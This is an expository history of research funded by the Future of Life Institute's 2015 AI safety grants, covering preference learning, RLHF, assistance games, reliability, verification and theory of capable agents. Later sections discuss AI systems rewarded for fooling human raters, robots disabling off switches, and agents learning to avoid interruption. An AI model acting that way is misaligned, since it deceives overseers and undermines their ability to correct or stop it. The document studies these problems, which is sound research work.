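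*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that people's preferences can be easier to learn when they choose without knowing all the facts. It examines repeated choices between two options, such as a doctor's decisions about whether to treat patients. If a patient is almost certainly ill, nearly every doctor will treat, so the choice reveals little about the doctor's preferences. When the diagnosis is doubtful, the choice depends more on how the doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed illness. With enough uncertain cases, an algorithm can identify this trade-off exactly, even if the doctor does not always choose optimally. The result covers only separate yes-or-no decisions, which are much simpler than the plans of Alice and Beth.

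### Counterfactual oversight and human feedback

Christiano's project focused on supervision. A person can keep control of a machine by approving every decision, but this becomes slow and expensive as the machine gets more capable. A machine that pursues a fixed goal without supervision is fast, but dangerous if the goal is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes Christiano's intermediate approach, in which the machine does what a human operator would have done if she had been involved.

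For example, an office assistant might handle 1,000 requests a day while its operator has time for only ten. If the assistant cannot tell in advance which ten she will handle, it can learn from those and treat the rest as she would have. Christiano identified two difficulties. The machine may predict the operator wrongly and do harm, and some tasks may be too complicated for her to judge without help. The second difficulty matters more as machines improve, because predicting her judgment perfectly is no use if she is confused about the task.

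It is not certain that Christiano took the money. FLI described the $50,000 only as a recommended amount, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, used the same wording more than a year after the announcement. FLI's *Supervising AI Growth* (2016), a profile of Christiano, is part of a series on the funded research, which suggests that FLI regarded him as a grantee. An acknowledgment of the grant in a paper would be better evidence.

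The question matters because Christiano became the first author of a very influential paper on training machines with human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a method in three repeating steps:

1. An agent acts in a video game or a simulated robot body, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
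2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network learns to score clips so that it can predict these choices, and the agent trains to get a high predicted score.

The network uses the scores to predict which clip the person will choose. If two clips have total scores of 2 and 1, it gives the first a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. When the person's answer differs from the prediction, the network adjusts the scores.

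With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for that task. People had to keep judging while the agent learned. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

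This resembles counterfactual oversight. In both, a machine learns to stand in for a person who would be impractical to consult every time, and in the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. But the resemblance doesn't establish that the grant led to the method. Christiano was working at OpenAI when the paper appeared, and Filan (2021) notes that he later led its team on aligning language models. Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and did not mention FLI. They acknowledged that their basic approach followed work from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and others, and that their way of collecting judgments closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, all of which predates the 2015 program.

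Evans and FLI's co-founder Krakovna read drafts of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and Amodei, a co-author, had served on FLI's review panel. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their method can be seen as an instance of the game designed by Russell's group, with a human who can only state preferences. FLI had partly funded the work on that game, but the comparison does not mean that they derived their method from it. This evidence does not support a claim that FLI paid for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

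The 2017 method also left Evans's problem largely unsolved. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This handles carelessness but not a bias that most of the judges share.

### Moral judgments

Conitzer's team wanted to build a system that makes plausible moral judgments. According to its summary on the Future of Life Institute's website, AI systems that weigh only consequences leave out much of what people consider, including rights, family roles, past promises and intentions. A hospital robot that has promised to bring one patient a blanket might give it to a slightly colder patient it meets on the way if it weighs only consequences. Many people would think the promise should count for something, and the team wanted to find out how much.

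Conitzer's team planned to collect morally relevant features from philosophy, surveys and machine learning, then weigh them using game theory and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences). The team also hoped that people could compare their own judgments with the system's and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something. This raises the same difficulty as Evans's work, because a system that learns morality from people's judgments will also learn their partiality unless someone identifies which judgments are mistakes.

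Rossi's project dealt with ethical principles and safety constraints in systems that help groups make decisions. When FLI announced the grants, she said its mix of disciplines filled a gap in international funding.

Weld's interest in safe planning dated back to his 1994 paper with Etzioni. FLI's later list of project summaries omits the investigators' names, but one summary is almost certainly his. According to that summary, planning algorithms search through possible sequences of actions with no understanding of harm, so they cannot tell good side effects from bad ones. The aim was a set of social norms that people could trust a machine not to "knowingly violate". The word "knowingly" limits the promise, because a machine with a poor understanding of the world could still cause harm without breaking its rules. Sotala's small project concerned how a machine might learn human values by forming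 concepts as people do.

### Assistance games in 2025

Researchers now often call the game that Russell's group designed an *assistance game*. For years they could solve these games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant must infer from the person's actions where to put or remove blocks.

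A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, split the task into two parts. Their system predicts the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves. In simulation, it built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

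Laidlaw and colleagues also had to model human error. A simulated person who chose nearly optimally was too fast, finishing 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Simulated people who only imitated recorded behaviour were too slow, finishing about 17 per cent. A combination of imitation and planning reached 44 per cent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. The recordings came from only five people.

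Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the final assistant than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

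Laidlaw and colleagues want to use assistance games to train language models in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, with its variants, was a standard part of training general AI assistants by 2025. They object mainly that a model trained on people's ratings is rewarded for fooling the raters. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by deception and has a reason to ask when it is unsure. This works in Minecraft because the researchers have the plan and can check every block. For conversations, they suggest that a second language model could judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task, but the method would then work only as well as that model's judgments. They did not compare their assistant with one trained by the full human-feedback method, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

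For the 2025 work, they credited a grant from the National Science Foundation and another to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from Open Philanthropy, the second funder of the 2015 program. A line of research that FLI had helped to fund in 2016 was still active nine years later.

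## Funded work on reliability, verification and explanation

A machine that has learned what its owner wants can still misclassify a photograph, run faulty software or act on tampered data. Ten of the 37 grants funded research on such failures. Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Brian Ziebart and Fuxin Li worked on systems operating in unfamiliar conditions, while Benjamin Rubinstein studied deliberate attacks. André Platzer, Alex Aiken and Stefano Ermon sought mathematical guarantees. Manuela Veloso and Long Ouyang tried to improve communication between machines and their users.

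A learning system that passes its tests may still do badly in new conditions, usually without warning. The summary of Liang's project on the Future of Life Institute's website gives the example of a self-driving system that performs well in most conditions but may fail badly in a natural disaster.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with correct ones supplied by people, but nobody supplies these once the system is in use. A hospital that buys software trained on another hospital's scans may not learn how often the software is wrong unless doctors recheck the results. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate the error rate from unlabeled data. Their method needs three sources of evidence about each case, which must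 be independent of one another given the correct answer.

In a simplified case, three classifiers each answer +1 or −1. The two correct answers are equally common, and each classifier errs equally often on both. Each classifier's score is the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so 90 per cent accuracy gives a score of 0.8. Although these scores are not directly observable, it is possible to count how often two classifiers agree. If their mistakes are independent, the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their scores.

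Suppose this figure is 0.48 for the first and second classifiers, 0.56 for the first and third, and 0.42 for the second and third. Then

a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64.

The first classifier's score is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, gives an accuracy of 80 per cent for the second and 85 per cent for the third.

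A score of −0.8 would also fit the agreement figures, because its square is also 0.64, so the figures cannot show whether the three classifiers are good or usually wrong. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of software that distinguishes the digit 0 from the digit 1 in a place where people have swapped the two names. Their method assumes the most favourable labeling, so users need some other reason to believe the classifiers are right more often than not.

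The estimate can be badly wrong if the classifiers share their mistakes. Suppose the first two are copies of each other, the third is independent, and all three are 80 per cent accurate. The copies always agree, which gives a figure of 1, and each has a figure of 0.36 with the third. The calculation for the first classifier is now 1 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, so it appears perfect although it is wrong one time in five. The third appears to be only 68 per cent accurate. Agreement among today's language models would also be weak evidence of accuracy, because they learn from much of the same text and may share its errors.

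Steinhardt and Liang credited a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene with the idea as it applies to classifiers with fixed categories. They extended it to measures of error that account for a classifier's confidence, and to sequences of related answers. They also proved that the amount of data needed does not depend on the size of each input. Halving the permitted error in the estimate takes about four times as many cases. The method needs more data if one category is rare, because it may take many cases to find an example.

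They tested the method on handwritten digits, but had to alter the pictures to make the assumption true. They built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of these images and accurately estimated its error on 10,000 others, whose brightness they had distorted by varying amounts. They also used the method to retrain the classifier without new labels. Under heavy distortion, the retrained version did about as well as one trained on labeled distorted images, but under light distortion it did worse than the original.

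The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it does not show how often real data have three independent views. Steinhardt and Liang called this requirement the most restrictive part of their framework, and they did not know whether anyone could estimate the error when the views were partly dependent.

### Declining to answer

A system can also deal with unfamiliar questions by leaving some of them unanswered. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates English questions into a formal language that a database can process. It answers only when every rule consistent with its training examples gives the same answer.

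Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its translation. The examples don't show whether the symbol for a city comes from "cities" or from "in", or whether the symbol for area comes from "area" or from "of". Four sets of rules therefore fit the examples. All four give the same translation of "area of Ohio", because the system can get it by taking "cities in Ohio", subtracting "cities in Iowa" and adding "area of Iowa". They don't all give the same translation of the single word "area", so the system returns "don't know".

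A realistic problem can have infinitely many consistent rules. Khani and colleagues proved that comparing two of them, chosen at random in a suitable way, is enough. If those two agree on an input, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about the geography of the United States, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system gave a complete translation for 59 per cent of the test questions, about 165, and every one was correct. The best existing system got 91.1 per cent right but could not guarantee any particular answer. They warned that the two figures were not quite comparable, partly because the other systems relied on more hand-designed features. They suggested using their method to certify the answers it could and leaving the rest to people.

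The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is among those the system considers. A rule that gives each word a single meaning cannot handle "largest", which means longest for a river and biggest for a city, so the researchers used pairs of words. Even then, their assumptions were not strictly true of GeoQuery, so the system's perfect record there was an experimental result that the theorem did not guarantee. This method would be much harder to apply to a large language model. Enormous numbers of settings would fit the model's training text about equally well, and if all of them had to agree before it answered, it would not answer most questions.

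Ziebart's project would have the system reduce its confidence instead of refusing to answer. Many standard classifiers become more confident as inputs become less like the cases they learned from. A common type adds up the evidence and turns the total into a probability. If an input unlike any the system has seen raises the total from 1 to 5, the probability rises from 73 to 99 per cent.

According to the project summary, Ziebart proposed to ask what the worst case is that still matches past observations. This can be pictured as a game in which a predictor states a probability for each answer, and an adversary then chooses the truth that makes the prediction look worst while respecting the patterns in the training data. The adversary has little freedom near familiar cases, so the predictor can be confident there. Far from them, the adversary can choose either of two answers, so the predictor's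 safest choice is to give each a probability of 50 per cent.

This caution may leave a system unsure about a new case that it would have judged correctly. The method also assumes that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. It would help if a hospital began to see older patients, but might not if a new disease produced the same symptoms as an old one. Liang's team planned to use a similar worst-case method, so FLI funded two groups to pursue related ideas.

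Li proposed to give deep networks a measure of confidence by estimating how far a new image lay from the region where training had made the network reliable. A robot could then avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when the distance was large. His summary noted that imperceptible changes to an image could make such networks fail.

Rubinstein studied people who look for these changes on purpose. A spammer can reword a message until it passes the filter, or send the filter messages that corrupt its training. In both cases the attacker looks for the change that causes the most useful mistake. Developers train many systems by calculating how to adjust the model to reduce its errors. Rubinstein's planned software would use the same calculus to find changes to the data that increase the errors. He wanted to let developers measure a system's weaknesses before an attacker found them.

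### Noticing the unfamiliar

Dietterich's project, which Etopia News (2015) lists as "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation", dealt with "unknown unknowns", in the words of its summary. A planner that weighs the probabilities of rain and traffic can still fail because of something its designers never included. Dietterich wanted a system to detect unexpected situations, act cautiously and ask a person for help. It would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful remaining one.

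One way to find anomalies is to estimate how densely past cases cluster around a new one. This takes an impractical amount of data when each case has many features. With the usual methods, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data if there are 10 features, and nearly 12,000 times as much if there are 50. Yet in practice, anomaly detectors often work well with many features and modest amounts of data. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, by Siddiqui, Fern, Dietterich and a fourth author, offered an explanation.

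They considered detectors that watch for rare patterns, such as a program that opens an unusual combination of files. For each pattern h, the detector compares P(h), the share of past cases that fit it, with U(h), the share that would fit it by chance:

f(h) = P(h) / U(h).

A pattern that fits 1 per cent of past cases but would fit 50 per cent by chance has a value of 0.02 and is suspicious. A rarer pattern that fits 0.1 per cent, exactly as chance predicts, has a value of 1 and is not suspicious. The detector flags any case that fits a pattern whose estimated value is close to or below a chosen threshold, τ. It can also report the pattern, so that a person can see why the case was flagged.

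No finite amount of data can separate values that lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, so Siddiqui and colleagues allowed a margin, ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector must flag every case that fits a pattern at or below τ and pass every case whose patterns are all above τ + ε. In between, it may do either. For a finite set of patterns, H, the number of past cases it needs grows in proportion to

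(1/ε²) × (log |H| + log(1/δ)).

The number of past cases the detector needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns. Going from 20 yes-or-no features to 40 raises the number of combinations to watch from about a million to about a trillion, but the detector needs only about twice as many past cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Siddiqui and colleagues proved a similar result for infinite sets of patterns that are not too complex.

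They then tested the method on three public data sets with between 9 and 50 features, in which 0.9 to 5 per cent of the cases were anomalies. They varied the number of training cases from 16 to about 33,000 and averaged 50 runs at each size. Performance levelled off at around 1,024 cases, even on the data with 50 features. The simple detector matched or beat Isolation Forest, one of the best existing methods, on two of the sets and did slightly worse on the third.

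On one data set, the simplest patterns worked best however much data the detector had, and in at least two tests performance fell as the data increased. Siddiqui and colleagues attributed these odd results to a mismatch between rarity and what people mean by an anomaly. A detector can estimate rarity very accurately and still flag harmless oddities. It may also miss a dangerous event that resembles ordinary ones, and theorems about sample size don't rule out that error.

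Dietterich's group later studied how to detect objects from categories that a classifier had never seen, which they called aliens. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) observed that no existing algorithm could guarantee how many aliens it would detect under general assumptions. In a longer article for a machine learning journal, they described a method that needs one set of cases known to contain no aliens, another that mixes familiar cases with aliens, and an upper limit on the share of aliens in the mixture.

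Comparing the two sets makes it possible to estimate what share of the aliens an alarm catches without identifying any of them. Suppose the alarm goes off for 5 per cent of the clean cases and for 135 of 1,000 mixed ones, and that 100 of the mixed cases are aliens. The 900 familiar cases should account for about 45 alarms. The other 90 must come from the aliens, so the alarm catches about 90 per cent of them. The estimate will be wrong if the assumed number of aliens is wrong.

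In a talk at Carnegie Mellon, Dietterich (2020) presented the 2016 theory alongside work on aliens, on learning from analysts' feedback and on finding faults in a network of weather stations. Of the ten projects, this one has the clearest record of further research. It is also relevant in 2026, when AI systems face far more varied inputs than their developers can test in advance.

### Proof

Platzer studied machines that combine software with physical movement. The computer in a self-driving car makes decisions at intervals, while the car moves continuously. Tests can cover only some of the possible speeds and distances. During the grant, Platzer made major contributions to KeYmaera X, a program that helps engineers prove that such a system is safe at all of them. To use it, an engineer describes the controller's rules, writes equations for the movement, and states what must never happen.

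Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and its controller makes a decision every half second. If it brakes immediately, it stops in 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If it accelerates until the next decision, it covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second, and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the wall is more than 54.35 metres away. At 50 metres it could still stop, but half a second of acceleration would make a crash unavoidable.

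The proof relies on the car always having room to stop. The engineer has to show that this condition holds at the start, that every half-second cycle preserves it, and that the car cannot hit the wall while it holds. KeYmaera X does this with symbols in place of numbers, so one proof covers every speed and distance. The proof doesn't cover an icy road, where the brakes are weaker than in the equations.

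A theorem prover is software and may contain errors, so Nathan Fulton and Platzer worked on a way to record these proofs as certificates that another program could check. The Future of Life Institute lists their paper among the results of the 2015 program.

Engineers can use this method if they can write equations for the machine and its surroundings. They have no such equations for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, let alone for a chatbot's behaviour. They can still prove things about a simpler part, such as the controller that determines when to brake.

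Aiken's project concerned errors in AI software. Many AI programs use probability to draw conclusions from evidence, and a mistake in the code may not make them crash. A medical program might report a 25 per cent chance of a disease when its own model implies 30 per cent, and no single patient's outcome would reveal the error. Aiken's team proposed a system that would take a probabilistic model, generate a program to draw conclusions from it, and prove that the program obeyed the laws of probability. They planned to start with four standard methods, each of which needed a different branch of mathematics.

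A proof of this kind shows that the program uses the model correctly, but the model itself may still be wrong. The Future of Life Institute compiled a selection of 43 papers in 2016, and none is about verified inference. The project had probably been running for only about a year, a short time for work that includes building a library of formal mathematics, so any results came later.

Ermon wanted answers with certificates of accuracy, which would be a weaker guarantee than proof of an exact answer but practical for larger problems. Exact methods of reasoning about probabilities are too slow for complicated situations. Approximate ones are faster, but most give no assurance about how large their errors may be.

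Several of his group's papers describe a way to count possibilities without listing them. Suppose a plan depends on 40 yes-or-no unknowns, which can combine in about a trillion ways, and a few of these combinations lead to a crash. Random sampling would probably miss them all. The software adds a random condition, such as "an even number of these 20 unknowns must be yes", which rules out about half of the crash combinations. If it can still find one after adding ten conditions but not after eleven, there are roughly 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, crash combinations in total. Repeating the procedure makes the estimate more reliable. Conditions that involve fewer unknowns are easier for the software to handle but less reliable at halving the total, and the group tried to overcome this drawback in one of the papers.

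### Explanation and intention

Veloso and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had mobile robots, called CoBots, that travelled through buildings on errands. To find out what a robot had done, people had to read its logs. Futurism's *Elon Musk backed Future of Life Institute gives out 7 million* described her project as work on making AI systems explain their decisions to humans. Two papers from 2016 are about *verbalization*, the group's term for a robot turning the record of its journey into ordinary language.

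People want different amounts of information. A visitor may only need to know that the robot went from the lift to an office on the same floor. An engineer looking for the cause of a delay may want the distance and time for each corridor. The robot could therefore vary how much detail it gave, which part of the route it described, and whether it used place names or map coordinates. The second paper described how a user could ask for a different version in conversation. According to the project summary, people would also be able to correct a robot after hearing its explanation.

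A CoBot's route existed as an explicit series of steps, so the software had an accurate record to translate. The software was better suited to describing what the robot had done than to justifying its choices. A large language model can produce a fluent account of its reasons, but it has no comparable record to translate, and the account may not describe how it reached its answer. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings, which is harder than the problem Veloso's group took on.

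Ouyang worked on communication from people to software. *Program synthesis* software writes a program from a short description or a few examples, but its results are often correct without being helpful. For example, it might return "a" when asked for a word that starts with the letter "a". Ouyang proposed drawing on research into how people infer each other's intentions from their words, so that the software would account for why a user had chosen a particular example.

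For instance, a user might give the examples "apple" and "ant", which fit both "words that start with a" and "all words". If one word in 20 starts with "a", someone picking two words at random to illustrate "all words" would get two "a" words only once in 400 times. The software should therefore strongly prefer the narrower reading. Russell's group used the same kind of reasoning in its game about paperclips and staples. Both methods depend on a good model of how people choose examples.

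### New problems and existing work

Open Philanthropy came to worry that researchers were relabeling existing work as AI safety, and these ten projects gave some grounds for that worry. FLI had wanted to fund research that nobody else would, but some of this research also attracted conventional funders. Khani and colleagues also thanked the National Science Foundation, and Siddiqui and colleagues also thanked DARPA.

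Fulton and Platzer presented their paper on proof certificates in January 2016, about four months after most of the projects were due to start, and two of the papers on Ermon's kind of probabilistic reasoning were on the programme of AAAI's conference that February. Conferences take time to review papers, so much of this work must have begun before the money arrived. Both projects could be useful for safety, but the researchers would probably have done similar work without the open letter.

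Dietterich's case is less clear. FLI did not introduce him to anomaly detection, since his group had published a set of tests for anomaly detectors in 2013, but the grant proposal used it for a different purpose, to make a system cautious when its model of the world was incomplete. In Liang's project, Khani and colleagues similarly took the idea of keeping every rule that fits the data, which goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1977 work, and used it to guarantee that a system would never give a wrong answer. Dietterich and Liang also helped organise a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning with researchers from MIRI.

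Interest in reliability was also growing within machine learning. Steinhardt and Liang wrote that they were partly responding to a challenge from Léon Bottou, who had spoken at one of the field's main conferences in 2015. Bottou wanted learning systems to come with contracts, as ordinary software components do, that state what they will deliver under given conditions. His reasons came from engineering and did not depend on any view about superintelligence, so research like Liang's would have had an audience, and possibly another funder, even without FLI.

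## Funded theory of highly capable agents

Six of the 37 grants, totaling about a tenth of the money, funded research on machines that nobody yet knew how to build. MIRI received the largest, $250,000, for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge and Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, took opposite approaches to self-improving machines. Bart Selman studied how fast such machines might advance, Seth Herd studied whether their goals would stay stable as they learned, and Adrian Weller studied whether other machines could be used to police them.

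### The case for toy models

Engineers could test a self-driving car, but not a machine more capable than any person, because none existed. MIRI proposed to study such machines through *toy models*, which keep one feature of a problem and leave out nearly everything else. One toy model of resistance to correction is a robot that loses half a point if it disables its off switch and expects to lose three points if it doesn't.

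MIRI's project summary, on the Future of Life Institute's website, compares this work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 he described a multistage rocket on paper and derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions. Real rockets also face air resistance, but engineers could start from his equation and add such complications later.

MIRI wanted better toy models of corrigible agents and a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. The standard theory places an agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard, but a real computer can damage or rewrite itself. Another problem was how to preserve a machine's goal when its picture of the world changes, for example, if the goal is defined in terms of atoms and the machine then learns physics in which atoms are no longer basic.

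Tsiolkovsky knew that Newton's laws would govern any rocket, but nobody in 2015 knew what kind of program would lead to highly capable AI. MIRI mostly assumed an agent with explicit goals that reasons about the consequences of its actions. If developers built something else, MIRI's theorems would still be true but might not apply to any machine in use, so the value of each result depends on how much it assumes. MIRI's best answer is that some obstacles arise under very few assumptions, since a machine pursuing almost any goal does worse if someone switches it off.

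### Why a machine cannot simply trust its successor

The priorities document had raised the problem of a machine that rewrites its own software and must prove that the new version is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, makes the difficulty precise. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P itself.

Suppose a robot's software may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will act safely. The new version uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster, and it will open a valve only after proving that doing so is safe. The old version therefore has to prove that if the new version can prove that opening the valve is safe, then opening it really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the old version can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would have to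 check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of installing a more capable version.

The original robot can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one. If the original has five extra axioms, each justifying trust in the system below it, it can begin a chain of five successors, the last of which cannot approve another.

By 2015 researchers had found partial solutions, but only as proofs on paper. Kumar planned to build simple agents that used these solutions inside theorem-proving software, which then had little support for programs that reason about their own reasoning. He hoped to find the difficulties and to encourage others to build better tools. In April 2016 he, Fallenstein and six others worked on related questions at a MIRI workshop. FLI's list of 43 publications from the program includes none by Kumar, so it doesn't show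 how far he got.

Löb's theorem restricts only machines that require a proof before they act. People trust colleagues without proving that the colleagues' reasoning is sound, and today's language models do not generate text by proving theorems.

### Experience in place of proof

Steunebrink wanted to abandon proof altogether. He argued in his summary that proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world, that Löb's theorem makes self-improving machines gradually lose trust in their successors, and that finding a useful change that a machine can prove beneficial takes either tremendous foresight or an impossibly long search.

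Steunebrink preferred *experience-based AI*, in which a machine makes very small, reversible additions to itself without first proving anything about them. It tests each addition over time, relies on it more if it works, and drops it if it fails. He planned to develop ways to guide such a machine's early growth and to test under pressure whether it kept to the limits people had set.

This avoids the problem of self-trust, but testing gives a weaker guarantee. If a change passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its designers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. That allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the estimate holds only if the later uses resemble the trials. Even if a machine can undo a change to its software, it may not be able to repair the damage the change has already done.

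AI developers now train a system, test it and correct it, which is much closer to what Steunebrink recommended than to relying on proof. His grant did not cause this, because testing was already normal practice in machine learning. His approach also predated the 2015 grants. FLI's list of the program's results includes a report on self-improvement from 2013.

Herd studied two dangers that any learning machine might face: *motivational drift*, in which its original motives change, and *representational drift*, in which its concepts change. With representational drift, a robot told to protect children might keep this goal but gradually learn a different idea of who counts as a child. Herd wanted to measure both kinds of drift in a neural network modelled on how the brain directs behaviour, which he placed in a very simple environment.

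### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

MIRI kept to mathematics but looked for a way to reason without certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguished two reasons a person may be unsure what a computer will print. The person may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss, or may know both the input and the program but not have worked out the output.

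Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss well, but not uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to give a claim at least as much probability as any statement that implies it. A reasoner who obeys them would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating it.

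Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. One program slowly proves theorems while other programs, called traders, buy and sell shares at each day's prices. The traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

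A trader *exploits* the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. At each point, the calculation considers every combination of true and false statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Three examples show how much follows from this:

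- Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for late digits, which nobody knows how to predict quickly. About one share in ten would pay out, so a trader could sell them at an average profit of 10 cents. It could limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before it made new ones. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.
- If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. Every price must therefore settle down.
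- Suppose the price of a statement that nobody can disprove fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but would collect an unlimited number of shares that might each pay $1. The price must therefore stay above zero.

To set the prices, the algorithm combines the orders of many possible traders into those of one large trader, and adds traders every day. It then looks for prices at which the large trader would not trade.

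Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from this kind of reasoning. Two of these are that a computer can run the algorithm and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They designed the algorithm to have these two and proved that ten others followed. No algorithm could have all 17, because some of them conflict. One of the ten is a form of self-trust, in which the algorithm learns to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the algorithm assigns probabilities and does not have to prove that its later reasoning is sound.

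They called the logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to prioritize questions. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. A price that will eventually approach 10 cents could be 90 cents tomorrow. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, added that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Logical induction answers a philosophical question well, but an engineer could not use it to make a machine safe.

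### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers*, a 2016 AAAI workshop paper by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, addressed a more practical problem. A machine that always chooses the highest-scoring action will find any serious mistake in the scoring. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts with actions that people already trust, such as those a competent worker might take. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses one of them at random.

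Suppose a worker is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would do $1 million of damage. The worker's expected damage is $100. With q = 0.1, the machine chooses at random among the 1,000 highest-scoring plans. If the harmful plan is one of them, the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it, and the expected damage is $1,000, ten times the worker's. A machine that always takes the top plan might choose the harmful one every time, because a plan that exploits a mistake in the scoring is likely to score well.

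The limit holds wherever the harmful plans fall in the ranking. If b(a) is the probability that the worker takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability of at most b(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a)c(a).

The sum is the harm expected from the worker, so with q = 0.1 the harm expected from the machine is at most ten times as great. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. With q = 0.01, the machine chooses from better-scoring plans, but the limit rises to a hundred times the harm expected from the worker.

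The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted actions are. If the worker has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, a tenfold increase means the machine's chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The machine must also choose a whole plan at once for the tenfold limit to hold. If it makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, the limit on harm from the whole sequence can rise to 10¹⁰ times the worker's expected harm. If a worker would find a cure for a disease only once in a billion attempts, the machine could find it reliably only with a q so small that the guarantee would be worthless.

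### Learning to avoid interruption

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied machines that are interrupted by people while still learning. They asked what a robot learns from repeated interruptions, whereas the off-switch game concerns a robot that decides whether to disable its off switch. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats the problem Orseau and Armstrong studied as one part of corrigibility.

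*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time spent going outside. A robot that treats the interruptions as part of its job will learn to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer that it bring in the boxes.

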